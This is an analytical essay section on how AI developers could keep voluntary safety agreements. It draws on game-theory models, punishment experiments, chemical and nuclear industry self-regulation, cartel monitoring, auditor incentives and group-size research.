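| Strategy | Signs? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing signatory | Yes | Works safely if its rival signs, and punishes a rival that cheats |
| Non-punishing signatory | Yes | Works safely if its rival signs, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely despite its promise |
| Open refuser | No | Works unsafely |
| Independent safe developer | No | Works safely anyway |

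Signatories work unsafely when their rival refuses to sign, so an open refuser can no longer win easily by racing against a slower developer. Using q = (1 − p) × s from the earlier race, an open refuser earns q/2 against either a signatory or another refuser. A signatory also earns q/2 against a refuser, but it earns 1/2 against another signatory. Leaving aside market income and the small costs of safety and signing, signatories therefore do better whenever q is below 1, however many refusers there are. With s at 1.5, q is below 1 at any setback risk above one third. At a risk of 70%, refusers needed only 18% of the population to spread when safe developers kept working safely against them, but they cannot spread against these signatories.

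In Han and colleagues' simulations, open refusers dominated in the low-risk innovation zone. Nobody could punish them for working unsafely there, so voluntary agreements avoided the over-regulation that efficient punishment had caused. Signatories that punished were the most common at intermediate risks, and developers that worked safely without signing were the most common at high risks. A company that refuses to sign an agreement may therefore still work safely.

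Cheats are harder to deal with than open refusers. A signatory that doesn't punish them is a second-order free-rider, leaving punishment to others, and it can lose the whole prize to a cheat. Signatories that do punish can prevent this if punishment is efficient. Suppose a punisher gives up 0.3 units of speed to slow a cheat by 1. The punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and the cheat's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher wins. If the punisher has to give up a full unit, it stops moving and the cheat still finishes. When punishment was this inefficient, some cheats survived in the simulations.

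Han and colleagues also tried having an outside institution punish the cheats, with similar results. But in this version the developers pay nothing for the institution's work, so the model doesn't address how they would fund it.

The model covers agreements between two developers, and the researchers leave larger ones for future work. If five companies signed an agreement that took effect only when all of them joined, one refusal would send all five back to unsafe work. By the same reasoning as before, each could then expect q/5 of the prize per round instead of 1/5. A company that put the setback risk at 70% would estimate q at 0.45, so refusing would more than halve its expected earnings and it would have good reason to sign. A company that put the risk at 20% would estimate q at 1.2 and prefer the unsafe race. The threat to abandon restraint can therefore persuade a company that refuses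 in the hope of exploiting its rivals, but not one that refuses because it thinks the danger is small. Carrying out the threat would make the whole industry less safe.

### The chemical industry's promise

The chemical industry tried a voluntary programme that did little to punish companies that broke their promises. In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on health, safety and the environment that all its members had to adopt. At first, members assessed their own progress, with no outside inspection required.

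King and Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their yearly releases of listed chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. They could then compare companies that had joined Responsible Care with chemical companies that hadn't.

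Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to pollute more for their size and line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster. Emissions fell across the industry during this period, but members reduced theirs more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

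Since companies chose whether to join, the comparison can't prove that Responsible Care slowed anyone down. Members may have had plants that were harder to clean up. Emissions also reflect only some of the programme's aims, which included preventing accidents. But the study is evidence against the idea that a public promise and peer pressure are enough. Enforcing the codes would have benefited all the members, but the association would have had to pay for inspections and risk losing dues-paying companies. The association later made independent certification a condition of membership.

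### The nuclear operators' inspectors

American nuclear power companies built a much stronger system. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees describes its first decade or so in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

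Members' dues pay for INPO, which makes it a form of pooled punishment. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other nuclear companies, visit each plant and grade how well it is run. Rees describes private meetings where chief executives learned one another's grades, so the head of a badly run company had to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also took INPO's evaluations into account, which gave companies a financial reason to cooperate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that could fine a company or close its plant, backed up both. Every American company that operated a nuclear plant joined INPO.

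The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked together. INPO criticised its management for years without much effect. In 1987, the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board of directors a scathing report on the company's response to its warnings, and the company's top executives soon left. Grades and embarrassment had not been enough to change a determined offender, but INPO's judgement had great influence once the regulator had acted.

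American nuclear plants ran more reliably and had fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1980s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees studied a single industry in depth and had no similar group of nuclear companies without an INPO to compare it with.

The Bhopal disaster also hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, yet members of Responsible Care, the industry's safety programme, improved more slowly than other companies. A shared reputation may therefore persuade companies to start a safety programme without making them follow it. The nuclear industry had inspectors who could find careless companies and a regulator that could punish them. Its task was also easier because most electricity companies at the time were regional monopolies, which could share safety lessons and tolerate delays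 without losing customers to one another. AI companies might lose customers to competitors if they did the same.

How far the nuclear example applies to AI depends partly on how the public would react to an accident. If people blamed only the company responsible, careful developers would have less reason to pay for inspecting the others. If people turned against AI as a whole, one developer's accident would hurt all the others, as it would in the nuclear industry. But nuclear operators also answered to one national regulator, which could close any plant in the country. A government could back an AI standards body in the same way only against companies within its reach, and another country's government might be willing to protect a company that refused to cooperate.

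## When violations are hard to see

A threat to punish violators is weaker when a norm has low observability, meaning that others cannot reliably tell whether a developer keeps it. INPO's inspectors could walk through a nuclear plant and watch how people ran it, but an AI developer's rivals usually cannot tell whether it tested a model for three months or three days.

### Deterrence with uncertain detection

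A developer that cares only about money will keep a norm if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from violating the norm.

In the four-player public goods game, a lone refuser gains 12 points, so any fine above 12 deters it if the others are certain to notice. If they notice half the time, the fine must exceed 24. If they notice less than 27% of the time, no fine is large enough, because the refuser has only 44 points to lose. Similarly, only a penalty above $10 billion would deter a company that could gain $1 billion by skipping tests and expects a one in ten chance of detection.

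According to this formula, doubling the penalty deters violations as much as doubling the chance of detection, but people may not behave that way. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, found that potential violators in a laboratory game responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment was, but not to its size. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (2010) reports that sanctions did not increase cooperation in a public goods game when enforcement was unlikely. Companies with legal departments may weigh rare, heavy penalties more carefully than these volunteers did.

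Audits can also lead to false accusations. Suppose an auditor examines 100 developers, 10 of which violate the norm. The audit catches 80% of violators but also flags 10% of innocent developers. It flags 8 violators and 9 innocent developers, so fewer than half of those flagged are guilty. Accusations become less reliable as compliance improves. If only 1 developer in 100 violated the norm, about 7% of those flagged would be guilty.

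False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that keeps the norm may still pay the penalty. What counts is how much a violation raises the chance of punishment:

(chance of punishment if guilty − chance if innocent) × penalty > gain.

In this example, a violation raises a developer's chance of being flagged from 10% to 80%, so the penalty must be at least 1.43 times the gain to deter it, compared with 1.25 times if there were no false alarms. An audit that flagged everyone would catch every violator but wouldn't deter violations, because developers who complied would face the same penalty.

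The auditor could punish only developers that fail two audits. If the two audits make independent errors, an average of 6.4 violators and 0.9 innocent developers will fail both, so 88% of those punished will be guilty. The penalty must then rise to 1.59 times the gain, because more violators escape. But if both audits rely on the same flawed test, many innocent developers will fail twice.

### Punishing on unreliable evidence

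Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, 2010) studied how people punish when reports of others' behavior may be wrong. They had 192 participants in Bonn, mostly students, play the four-player game in fixed groups for ten rounds. Players received a separate report on each group member's contribution. Depending on the group, each report was accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and otherwise showed a random wrong number between 0 and 20. In most groups, players could then give up 1 point to take 3 from another player.

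The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the groups achieved. A group scores 0% if nobody contributes or punishes, and 100% if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. The figures for accurate reports without punishment come from sessions that Herrmann and colleagues ran in the same laboratory.

| Accuracy of reports | Punishment possible? | Average contribution (out of 20) | Gain achieved, rounds 1–5 | Gain achieved, rounds 6–10 |
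|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |

Unreliable reports did almost no harm when players could not punish. When players could punish, groups whose reports were only 50% accurate ended up much poorer than groups without punishment.

Players punished more often when reports were less accurate, although Grechenig and colleagues had expected them to hold back when they might be punishing an innocent person. Players punished at 12.8% of their opportunities when reports were accurate, 17.5% when reports were 90% accurate and 25.2% when they were 50% accurate. They made each punishment slightly milder, but punished more in total.

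For each penalty point received, players who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 points, while those who had contributed at least the average lowered theirs by about 0.5. These reactions did not differ clearly between accurate and unreliable reports, so unreliable reports seem to have done harm because they led players to punish contributors more.

The evidence about small errors is less certain. With 90% accuracy, contributions were nearly as high as with perfect information, but players kept losing points to punishment. The difference in gains during the last five rounds was only borderline significant (p = 0.072).

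A longer game might give punishment time to become worthwhile. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, had 339 students play 50 rounds in groups of three. Each player either contributed all 20 points or kept them, and could gain 10 by keeping them. In half the versions, the public record wrongly listed 10% of contributors as having kept their points, but it never listed anyone who kept their points as a contributor. Each point spent on regular punishment took 3 points from the target, while each point spent on strong punishment took 6 and could push the target's earnings for the round below zero.

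| Punishment | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, 10% false alarms | Earnings, accurate record | Earnings, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

When the record was accurate, stronger punishment brought higher earnings. When it included false alarms, players earned the least under regular punishment, while strong punishment roughly made up for its cost. In a regression on individual decisions, Ambrus and Greiner found that players earned significantly less with regular punishment than with none, but the difference was not significant when they compared group averages (p = 0.319).

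Judging by their figures, regular punishment did so badly because groups spent points on it without making withholding unprofitable. With false alarms, a player recorded as withholding lost about 7 points on average, less than the 10 points gained by withholding. With strong punishment, the average loss was about 10 points. But even if three players always contribute, there is a 27% chance in each round that the record will wrongly list at least one of them as withholding, so punishment never died out as it did in the most cooperative groups with accurate records.

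Changing who decides on punishment may help more than changing its strength. In a later experiment, *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015), groups could punish only by majority vote. They cooperated more and earned more than when individuals punished on their own, even when the record contained errors, mainly because votes prevented players from punishing contributors out of spite. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer and colleagues, 2016) found that giving one player all the power to punish stopped the misdirected punishment but did not increase cooperation.

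### Breakdowns that keep an agreement alive

Companies that secretly fix prices also have to police one another with poor information. Their agreements harm customers, but they show how rivals can hold one another to a promise that courts will not enforce. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm knows the market price and its own output, but not what the others produce. If the price drops, a member may have cheated by producing too much, or customers may be buying less.

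The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then return to the agreement. A firm that cheats earns more at first but makes a period of normal competition more likely.

For example, suppose each firm earns 10 per month while the agreement is working and 6 per month during a breakdown. A firm that cheats earns 11, but raises the monthly chance of triggering a breakdown from 5% to 15%. If breakdowns last two months, a firm that always cheats averages 9.85 per month and one that never cheats averages 9.64, so cheating pays. If breakdowns last three months, the averages are 9.45 for the cheating firm and 9.48 for the honest one, so cheating no longer pays. But even when every firm is honest, the agreement still breaks down after an average of 20 good months because demand happens to fall.

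In the model, the firms know that nobody has cheated, because cheating would have been unprofitable. They still stop cooperating when prices are low, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices. Green and Porter describe an industry in which cooperation breaks down about once a year for ten weeks, and note that these figures resemble estimates for American railway freight in the 1880s.

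A lapse in safety testing could similarly help a norm survive. If several AI developers cut their testing after rumours about a rival and restored it a few months later, the episode might discourage future violations. If they never restored it, the norm would have unravelled. But this is a dangerous way to enforce a safety norm. A price war costs companies money and benefits their customers, whereas a few months of careless development could cause an irreversible accident. Green and Porter's firms also must punish everyone because they cannot identify or isolate a cheat. Developers that could identify the violator would not need to abandon their own precautions.

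### How real cartels ended

Cartels last longer than one would expect if secret cheating usually destroyed them. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed many studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. Internal conflict or defection ended ten of the 23 international cartels in one sample. But in the 19 industries that researchers had studied in most depth, the most common cause of collapse was the entry of new competitors, which ended just over a third of the cartels.

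*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Almost 80% ended when the authorities intervened, and the paper attributed only six breakups mainly to cheating. Members of many other cartels cheated occasionally without destroying them.

The vitamin B6 cartel shows how outsiders can end an agreement even if its members keep their promises. Chinese producers' share of the world market grew from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by 1994 the members had decided the agreement was no longer viable. A safety norm that slowed its followers could fail in the same way if customers moved to a developer that had never accepted it.

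Successful cartels put a lot of effort into monitoring. Members exchanged sales figures or sent them to a trade association or an independent auditor. They often divided the market by territory, which made cheating easier to notice because a sale in another member's territory stood out. The makers of citric acid shared monthly sales figures, and if a company exceeded its quota, the following year it had to buy from one that had fallen short. About a third of the 81 cartels had some compensation scheme of this kind, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up.

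Cartels whose members retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. The cartels with the worst cheating also had the most reason to retaliate, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that price wars hold cartels together. The sample leaves out cartels that escaped conviction, and very short-lived ones may have escaped more often, so the true average lifespan may be shorter than the sample's.

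It can also be hard to say when an agreement has ended. Members of the organic peroxides cartel later disagreed about a period of tension around 1992. Two companies said one cartel had ended and another had begun, while a third said the original agreement had continued but worked badly.

### Judging strangers by a few past actions

In a large industry, companies may have to deal with partners they hardly know. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models a very large population whose members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Before choosing, each player sees a few randomly selected actions from the partner's past. A small share of players are committed, meaning they follow a fixed pattern of behaviour whether or not it benefits them.

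In some earlier models, strangers cooperated because they feared starting a chain of defection. A player who met a defector would defect against their next partner, who would then do the same, until cooperation collapsed everywhere. Heller and Mohlin show that such arrangements fail once there are even a few committed players.

Whether anything can replace them depends on whom players gain most by defecting against. If a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, universal defection is the only stable outcome. The players with the worst records are the most likely to defect again, so others do better to cooperate with them and defect against players with good records, which rewards having a bad record.

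If defecting is more tempting against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation can last as long as each player sees at least two of a partner's past actions. Players cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and defect if they see two or more. A few committed defectors do not destroy cooperation, because the other players defect against them and continue to cooperate with everyone else.

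The short AI race described earlier, where unsafe work earns q times the prize per round against a safe rival, belongs to this more hopeful group. Compared with safe work, unsafe work gains a developer q − 1/2 against a safe rival and q/2 against an unsafe one. The gain is larger against an unsafe rival whenever q is below 1, which is true in every case where the race is a social dilemma.

Cooperation is harder if players can see that a past meeting ended in conflict but not who caused it. It then survives only if a player who exploits a cooperator gains less than half of what the victim loses. In the AI race, the victim loses 1/2, so q must be below 0.75. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, this requires a setback risk above 50%.

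Heller and Mohlin find that the best records show only how a player treated partners who cooperated. Players can then defend themselves against defectors without damaging their own reputations, and cooperation can be stable in any social dilemma of this type. A public record of AI developers' conduct might work better if it separated unprovoked violations from responses to another developer's violations. But these results apply better to an industry with many smaller developers than to a handful of familiar rivals.

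### What outsiders can see of AI development

Violations of some AI safety norms are much easier to see than others.

| What outsiders can see | What they may miss |
|---|---|
| When a developer releases a model, and how the model behaves | How long the developer tested it, and how employees used it before release |
| Test results that the developer publishes | Tests that it skipped, or ran and did not report |
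| Large data centres, through satellite images and power connections | Whether the computers there are training a new model or serving customers, and which training methods they use |

These gaps could cause both missed violations and false accusations. A developer that releases models quickly may have skipped tests or found a faster way to run them, and a long delay may reflect careful testing or a shortage of computers.

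Developers can make a norm easier to enforce by choosing one whose violations are visible, as cartels did when they divided up territories. A promise to test carefully is hard to check, but if developers promise that an outside evaluator will publish a report before each release, everyone can see when a report is missing. This norm doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, though, and a company could publish every report on time while taking its biggest risks before release.

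Researchers have begun to work out how to verify agreements about less visible activities. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways for states to check one another's large-scale AI development. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. They warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or still needs rigorous testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose levels of assurance for company audits, from short examinations to continuous checks that would be hard to deceive.

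Using several methods raises the chance of detection but also the number of false alarms. If three independent methods each catch 50% of violations, together they catch 87.5%. If each also flags 5% of innocent developers, together they flag about 14%. Investigators could treat a single alarm as a reason to look more closely, and punish only when they find further evidence.

Insiders can be especially useful because they know what a company did not publish. Whistleblowers prompted the investigations of several cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample, including those in citric acid and the animal feed additive lysine. Some AI developers now let evaluators work inside the company, where they can also observe how it uses its models before release. But an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to report a violation.

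### Giving auditors a reason to look hard

Even an auditor with full access may not look carefully, since careful work costs more. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use an evolutionary model to study how a government should reward private regulators that check AI companies. They warn against paying regulators only for the violations they catch. Companies learn to take risks only when their regulator is careless, so a careful regulator finds no violations and doesn't get paid.

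Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor 2 more than a careless one, and a careless audit catches 20% of violations. Companies follow the norm if they expect a careful audit and violate it otherwise. If the government pays the auditor 20 for each violation caught, a careless auditor earns an average of 4 per audit, while a careful one finds no violations and loses 2.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend paying regulators every time, except when a regulator is later found to have missed a violation it should have caught. If the fee is 20, the careful auditor in this example earns 18 per audit after its extra costs. The careless one misses 80% of violations. If half of these are later discovered, it loses its fee 40% of the time and averages 12, so careful work pays better.

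This system depends on somebody discovering what the auditor missed, perhaps through an accident, a whistleblower or a second audit. In the example, if fewer than one in eight missed violations were discovered, the careless auditor would earn more than the careful one. The government would also have to distinguish negligence from bad luck, because even a careful auditor can miss a well-hidden violation.

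## Whether fewer developers make restraint easier to keep

When an industry has few developers, there are fewer to monitor, and each receives a larger share of the benefits their restraint protects. A safety norm should therefore last longer among four companies than among forty. The theory of repeated games supports this under some assumptions, but experiments on group size have produced conflicting results, mainly because adding members can change several other conditions too.

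### How many firms an agreement can hold

Suppose n equal firms agree to share a market, so each earns 1/n of the total profit every year. Any one of them could break the agreement and take the whole market for a year. After that, everyone competes and nobody earns anything. If a firm values next year's profit at δ times this year's, keeping the agreement is worth (1/n) / (1 − δ) to it, and breaking the agreement is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds if

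δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

An agreement between two firms can hold only if each puts a weight of at least 0.5 on the future. Four firms need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. The weight depends on how patient a firm is and how likely the market is to last. A company that sees a 25% chance each year of somebody permanently winning the AI race cannot have a weight above 0.75. An agreement among four such companies would barely hold at best, and one among five would fail.

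Quick detection can allow more firms to keep an agreement. If firms give next year 0.7 times the weight they give this year, at most three can keep an agreement when cheating goes unnoticed for a year. If the others respond within three months, the relevant weight is the one on the next quarter, about 0.91, and the agreement can hold among eleven firms.

In this market, each additional firm makes cheating more tempting because there is more to take from the others, but this isn't true of every group. Suppose players in the public goods game contribute everything until someone withholds, and then all stop contributing forever. The table shows how much weight players must give the next round for contributing to be worthwhile. In one column, each contributed point returns 0.4 to every player, regardless of group size. In the other, it returns a fixed total of 1.6, so each player's return shrinks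 as the group grows.

| Players | Weight needed, 0.4 per player | Weight needed, 1.6 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

When the return per player is constant, a player always gains 12 points by withholding, but a breakdown destroys much more in a large group, so cooperation becomes easier to sustain as the group grows. Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, also find that adding members both encourages free-riding and strengthens the incentive to cooperate.

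These calculations assume that 39 players would all give up their gains because one didn't cooperate. *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, models players who cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round. In groups of three or more, a player who stops cooperating in response to a defector also hurts those who still cooperate, as a company would if it cut its testing because another refused to test. Tolerating a few defectors avoids this damage but lets them profit. If players tolerate none, they can protect cooperation once it is common, but they rarely get it started. Boyd and Richerson found that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

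### Group size in the laboratory

Early experiments gave little support to the idea that large groups cooperate less. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten, and varied the return on a contribution separately from the number of players. Larger groups cooperated less when the return per player fell as the group grew, but size had no significant effect when that return stayed the same.

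Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. Most of their 1,908 participants were students who made one decision every few days and earned extra course credit instead of cash. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) list the average contributions in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, as a share of what players could have given:

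| Group size | Return of 0.30 per player | Return of 0.75 per player |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% |
| 40 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 40% | 38% |

The largest groups contributed about twice as much as groups of four at the lower return, but size made no clear difference at the higher return. These averages may understate cooperation, because the software recorded a contribution of zero for students who forgot to log in. In three experiments, groups of 40 who played for cash contributed even more.

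Isaac and colleagues suggest that players contribute in the hope that others will respond. At a return of 0.30, a player who gives one token loses 0.70. To offset that loss, the other members of a group of four must give an average of 0.78 tokens each, while in a group of 40 they need to give only 0.06. A player in the large group can therefore gain overall even if most of the others give very little.

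AI companies at the frontier are closer in number to the small groups, which Nosenzo and colleagues studied in more detail. Their 364 students played ten rounds in fixed groups. With a return of 0.30, groups of eight again contributed more than groups of four (23% against 11%). With a return of 0.75, the order reversed:

| Group size | First round | Average over ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
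| 2 | 77% | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 71% | 55% | 25% |
| 4 | 74% | 65% | 31% |
| 8 | 77% | 49% | 19% |

All of these groups started out equally cooperative, but contributions fell faster in larger ones. Groups of two cooperated significantly more than groups of eight, even though full cooperation was worth far more to a group of eight. Groups of four cooperated somewhat more than groups of three, but that difference was not statistically significant.

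One possible reason is that larger groups are more likely to include a free-rider who discourages the others from cooperating. If 23% of people are free-riders, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, 59% of pairs would contain none, compared with 12% of groups of eight. Nosenzo and colleagues also review experiments in which players run competing firms. Pairs of firms often keep prices high or output low, but this cooperation usually disappears with four or five firms.

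It is less clear why Isaac and colleagues found no such decline at the same return of 0.75. Their groups of four contributed only 43% on average, compared with 65% in the later experiment, so there was less cooperation to lose. Their players also saw only the group's total contribution, whereas Nosenzo and colleagues showed players what each member had given, which made a single free-rider much easier to notice.

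### When another contributor stops mattering

The games in these experiments also differ in how much an additional cooperator adds to the total benefit. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2014) tested this with online participants who each made a single decision. In a public goods game where every contributed cent paid half a cent to each player, groups of 40 cooperated significantly more than groups of four. In another game, each player could give up 10 cents to create 30 cents for the other players to share, so a cooperator created the same total benefit in a group of any size. In that game, groups of 11 cooperated less than pairs.

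Many real benefits of cooperation grow with the number of cooperators at first and then level off. To reflect this, Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, gave 1,195 participants a game in which each of the first ten cooperators added 5 cents to everyone's earnings and any others added nothing. If ten others cooperate, a player who withholds gains 10 cents and harms nobody. Cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points per additional member between groups of 3 and 15, then fell by about 0.2 points per member up to groups of 100. The exact shape is uncertain because the researchers chose 15 as the turning point after seeing that cooperation peaked there, and a standard test for a curve found no significant effect.

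Whether restraint would be harder in a larger AI industry depends on which of these games the industry resembles. If each new developer adds its own danger, each one's restraint protects the others as much as before, and the industry has more to gain from a norm. If new developers only divide the same customers and total risk, each one's restraint achieves less as their number grows, and the experiments suggest that cooperation would decline.

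### Watching and punishing in larger groups

A larger group has more potential punishers, but each may leave the punishing to someone else. In *Punishing free-riders* (Carpenter 2006), 735 students played in groups of five or ten that changed every round. Depending on the session, a player could monitor and punish all the other members, half of them, one, or none.

Groups of ten contributed at least as much as groups of five. When their members could punish everyone or half the group, contributions rose to nearly 100% by the last round. When each could punish only one other member, contributions were no higher than without punishment. For each penalty point they received, free-riders raised their next contribution by an estimated 0.3 francs (the game's currency) when everyone could punish them, 0.6 when half the group could, and 0.1 when a single player could. Carpenter thinks free-riders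 comply with a norm the group shares but resent criticism from one person.

Players in groups of ten did spend less on punishment, about 2.5 francs less each after adjusting for how much free-riding they saw, but the larger number of punishers outweighed this. However, each penalty took away 10% of the target's earnings, which were higher in larger groups, so each franc spent on punishment also removed more earnings there.

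Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2011) removed that advantage in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*. They compared groups of 4 and 40. Every token spent on punishment took three from the target. When a contributed token paid 0.4 to each player in both group sizes, punishment raised contributions about as much in the large groups as in the small ones, but players in the large groups spent more on it. When the return in the large groups was only 0.04, players there spent no more on punishment than players in the small groups, and it worked less well. Xu and colleagues suspect a coordination problem. If 30 contributors face 10 free-riders and nobody knows whom the others are punishing, some free-riders will be punished more than necessary and others not at all.

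Five AI companies could agree on whom to punish much more easily than 40 strangers could. But a small industry could still resemble Carpenter's weakest groups if each company knew only its closest competitor well enough to accuse it.

### Firms of different sizes

The members of all these groups had equal power. In the market example, if a firm with a share s could take over the whole market by cheating, it would have to put a weight of at least 1 − s on the future for restraint to be worthwhile. Smaller firms need a higher weight because they have less to lose from a breakdown. In an industry with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the largest firm needs a weight of at least 0.6 and the smallest needs at least 0.9, the same as a firm in a group of ten equal firms.

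But a small firm may not be able to take over the market. If the firm with 10% can only double its share for a year before the agreement ends, a weight of 0.5 is enough to deter it. If it cheats anyway, the other three lose only 10 of their combined 90 percentage points, so they may prefer to ignore the cheating.

The size of a firm that refuses to join also affects whether the others can keep their agreement. Suppose four equal firms cooperate while a fifth stays outside. Each of the four could still take the entire market for a year by breaking the agreement, but after that no firm would earn anything.

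| Refuser's market share | Share left for each of the four | Weight they need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 22.5% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.88 |

A refuser with half the market makes the agreement harder to keep by about as much as doubling its membership from four firms to eight. A refuser with a tenth of the market has little effect. In every row with a refuser, one firm in five refuses, so we can learn little from the number of refusers alone.

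### Influential developers in a network

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) study unequal influence in the race where unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. They place developers on a network. Each developer races separately against every developer it is linked to, adds up its earnings, and sometimes copies a neighbour that earns more. On a grid where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results are almost the same as when developers meet at random. The researchers then use networks of 1,000 developers that average about four links each, where most developers have only a few links and a small number of hubs have many.

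Unsafe work becomes less common in these unequal networks, especially at intermediate setback risks, where imitation would otherwise spread it. In a simplified example with a 50% setback risk, a safe developer earns 0.5 from a race against a safe rival (in units of the prize per round). An unsafe developer earns 0.75 against a safe rival and 0.375 against an unsafe one. A safe hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 10, while an unsafe developer with two links earns at most 1.5, so the hub's neighbours tend to copy it. An unsafe hub also attracts imitators, but once all 20 neighbours have copied it, it earns only 7.5. If the two hubs are linked, the unsafe one then has reason to copy the safe one.

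This works only if large developers look more successful because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, most of the benefit disappeared.

They also tested what happens if some developers always work safely, starting with the hubs, which have the most links. At a setback risk of 50% in a short race, making the hubs safe sharply reduced unsafe work among the others. Also making developers with fewer links safe helped less, and the improvement soon levelled off. Giving the safe hubs extra money or speed made only a slight difference. In a population without hubs, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

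In a long race, where market income matters more than the prize, one permanently safe developer in the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population safe. This happened even when the risk was so low that developers would have earned more from unsafe work. A regulator that controlled a few influential companies could therefore spread unnecessary caution as easily as necessary caution.

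Cimpeanu and colleagues did not test hubs that always refuse, but the same arithmetic suggests they would be hard to overcome. An unsafe hub surrounded by 20 unsafe neighbours still earns five times the maximum for an unsafe developer with two links. If the hub never changes, its neighbours will keep copying it. A refuser with few links would have far less influence.

### The frontier and its followers

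The AI industry has a few leading companies and many smaller developers, some of which release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. These labs are a tiny share of all AI developers, but if they kept to that pace, they would restrain much of the work on the most capable systems. If one of the four refused, the other three would face an equally strong rival, which is a much greater threat than a dozen smaller developers refusing.

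The further behind the followers are, the more restraint the leaders can exercise without losing their lead. Suppose a developer that refuses restraint is six months behind. If the leaders hold every finished model for three months of testing, its releases will be three months behind theirs instead of six, and the leaders can continue like this indefinitely. But if the leaders halve their speed of development while the other developer keeps its pace, it will catch up after a year. It might take longer if it depends on the leaders' published research or learns from their models' outputs, because its own progress would then slow too.

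A developer that refuses to join may be harmless at first but become important because the others hold back, like the Chinese producers whose growth ended the vitamin B6 cartel. An agreement among today's leading AI companies would need a way to bring in a developer that is behind before it catches up, or to relax the restraint if that developer refuses to join.

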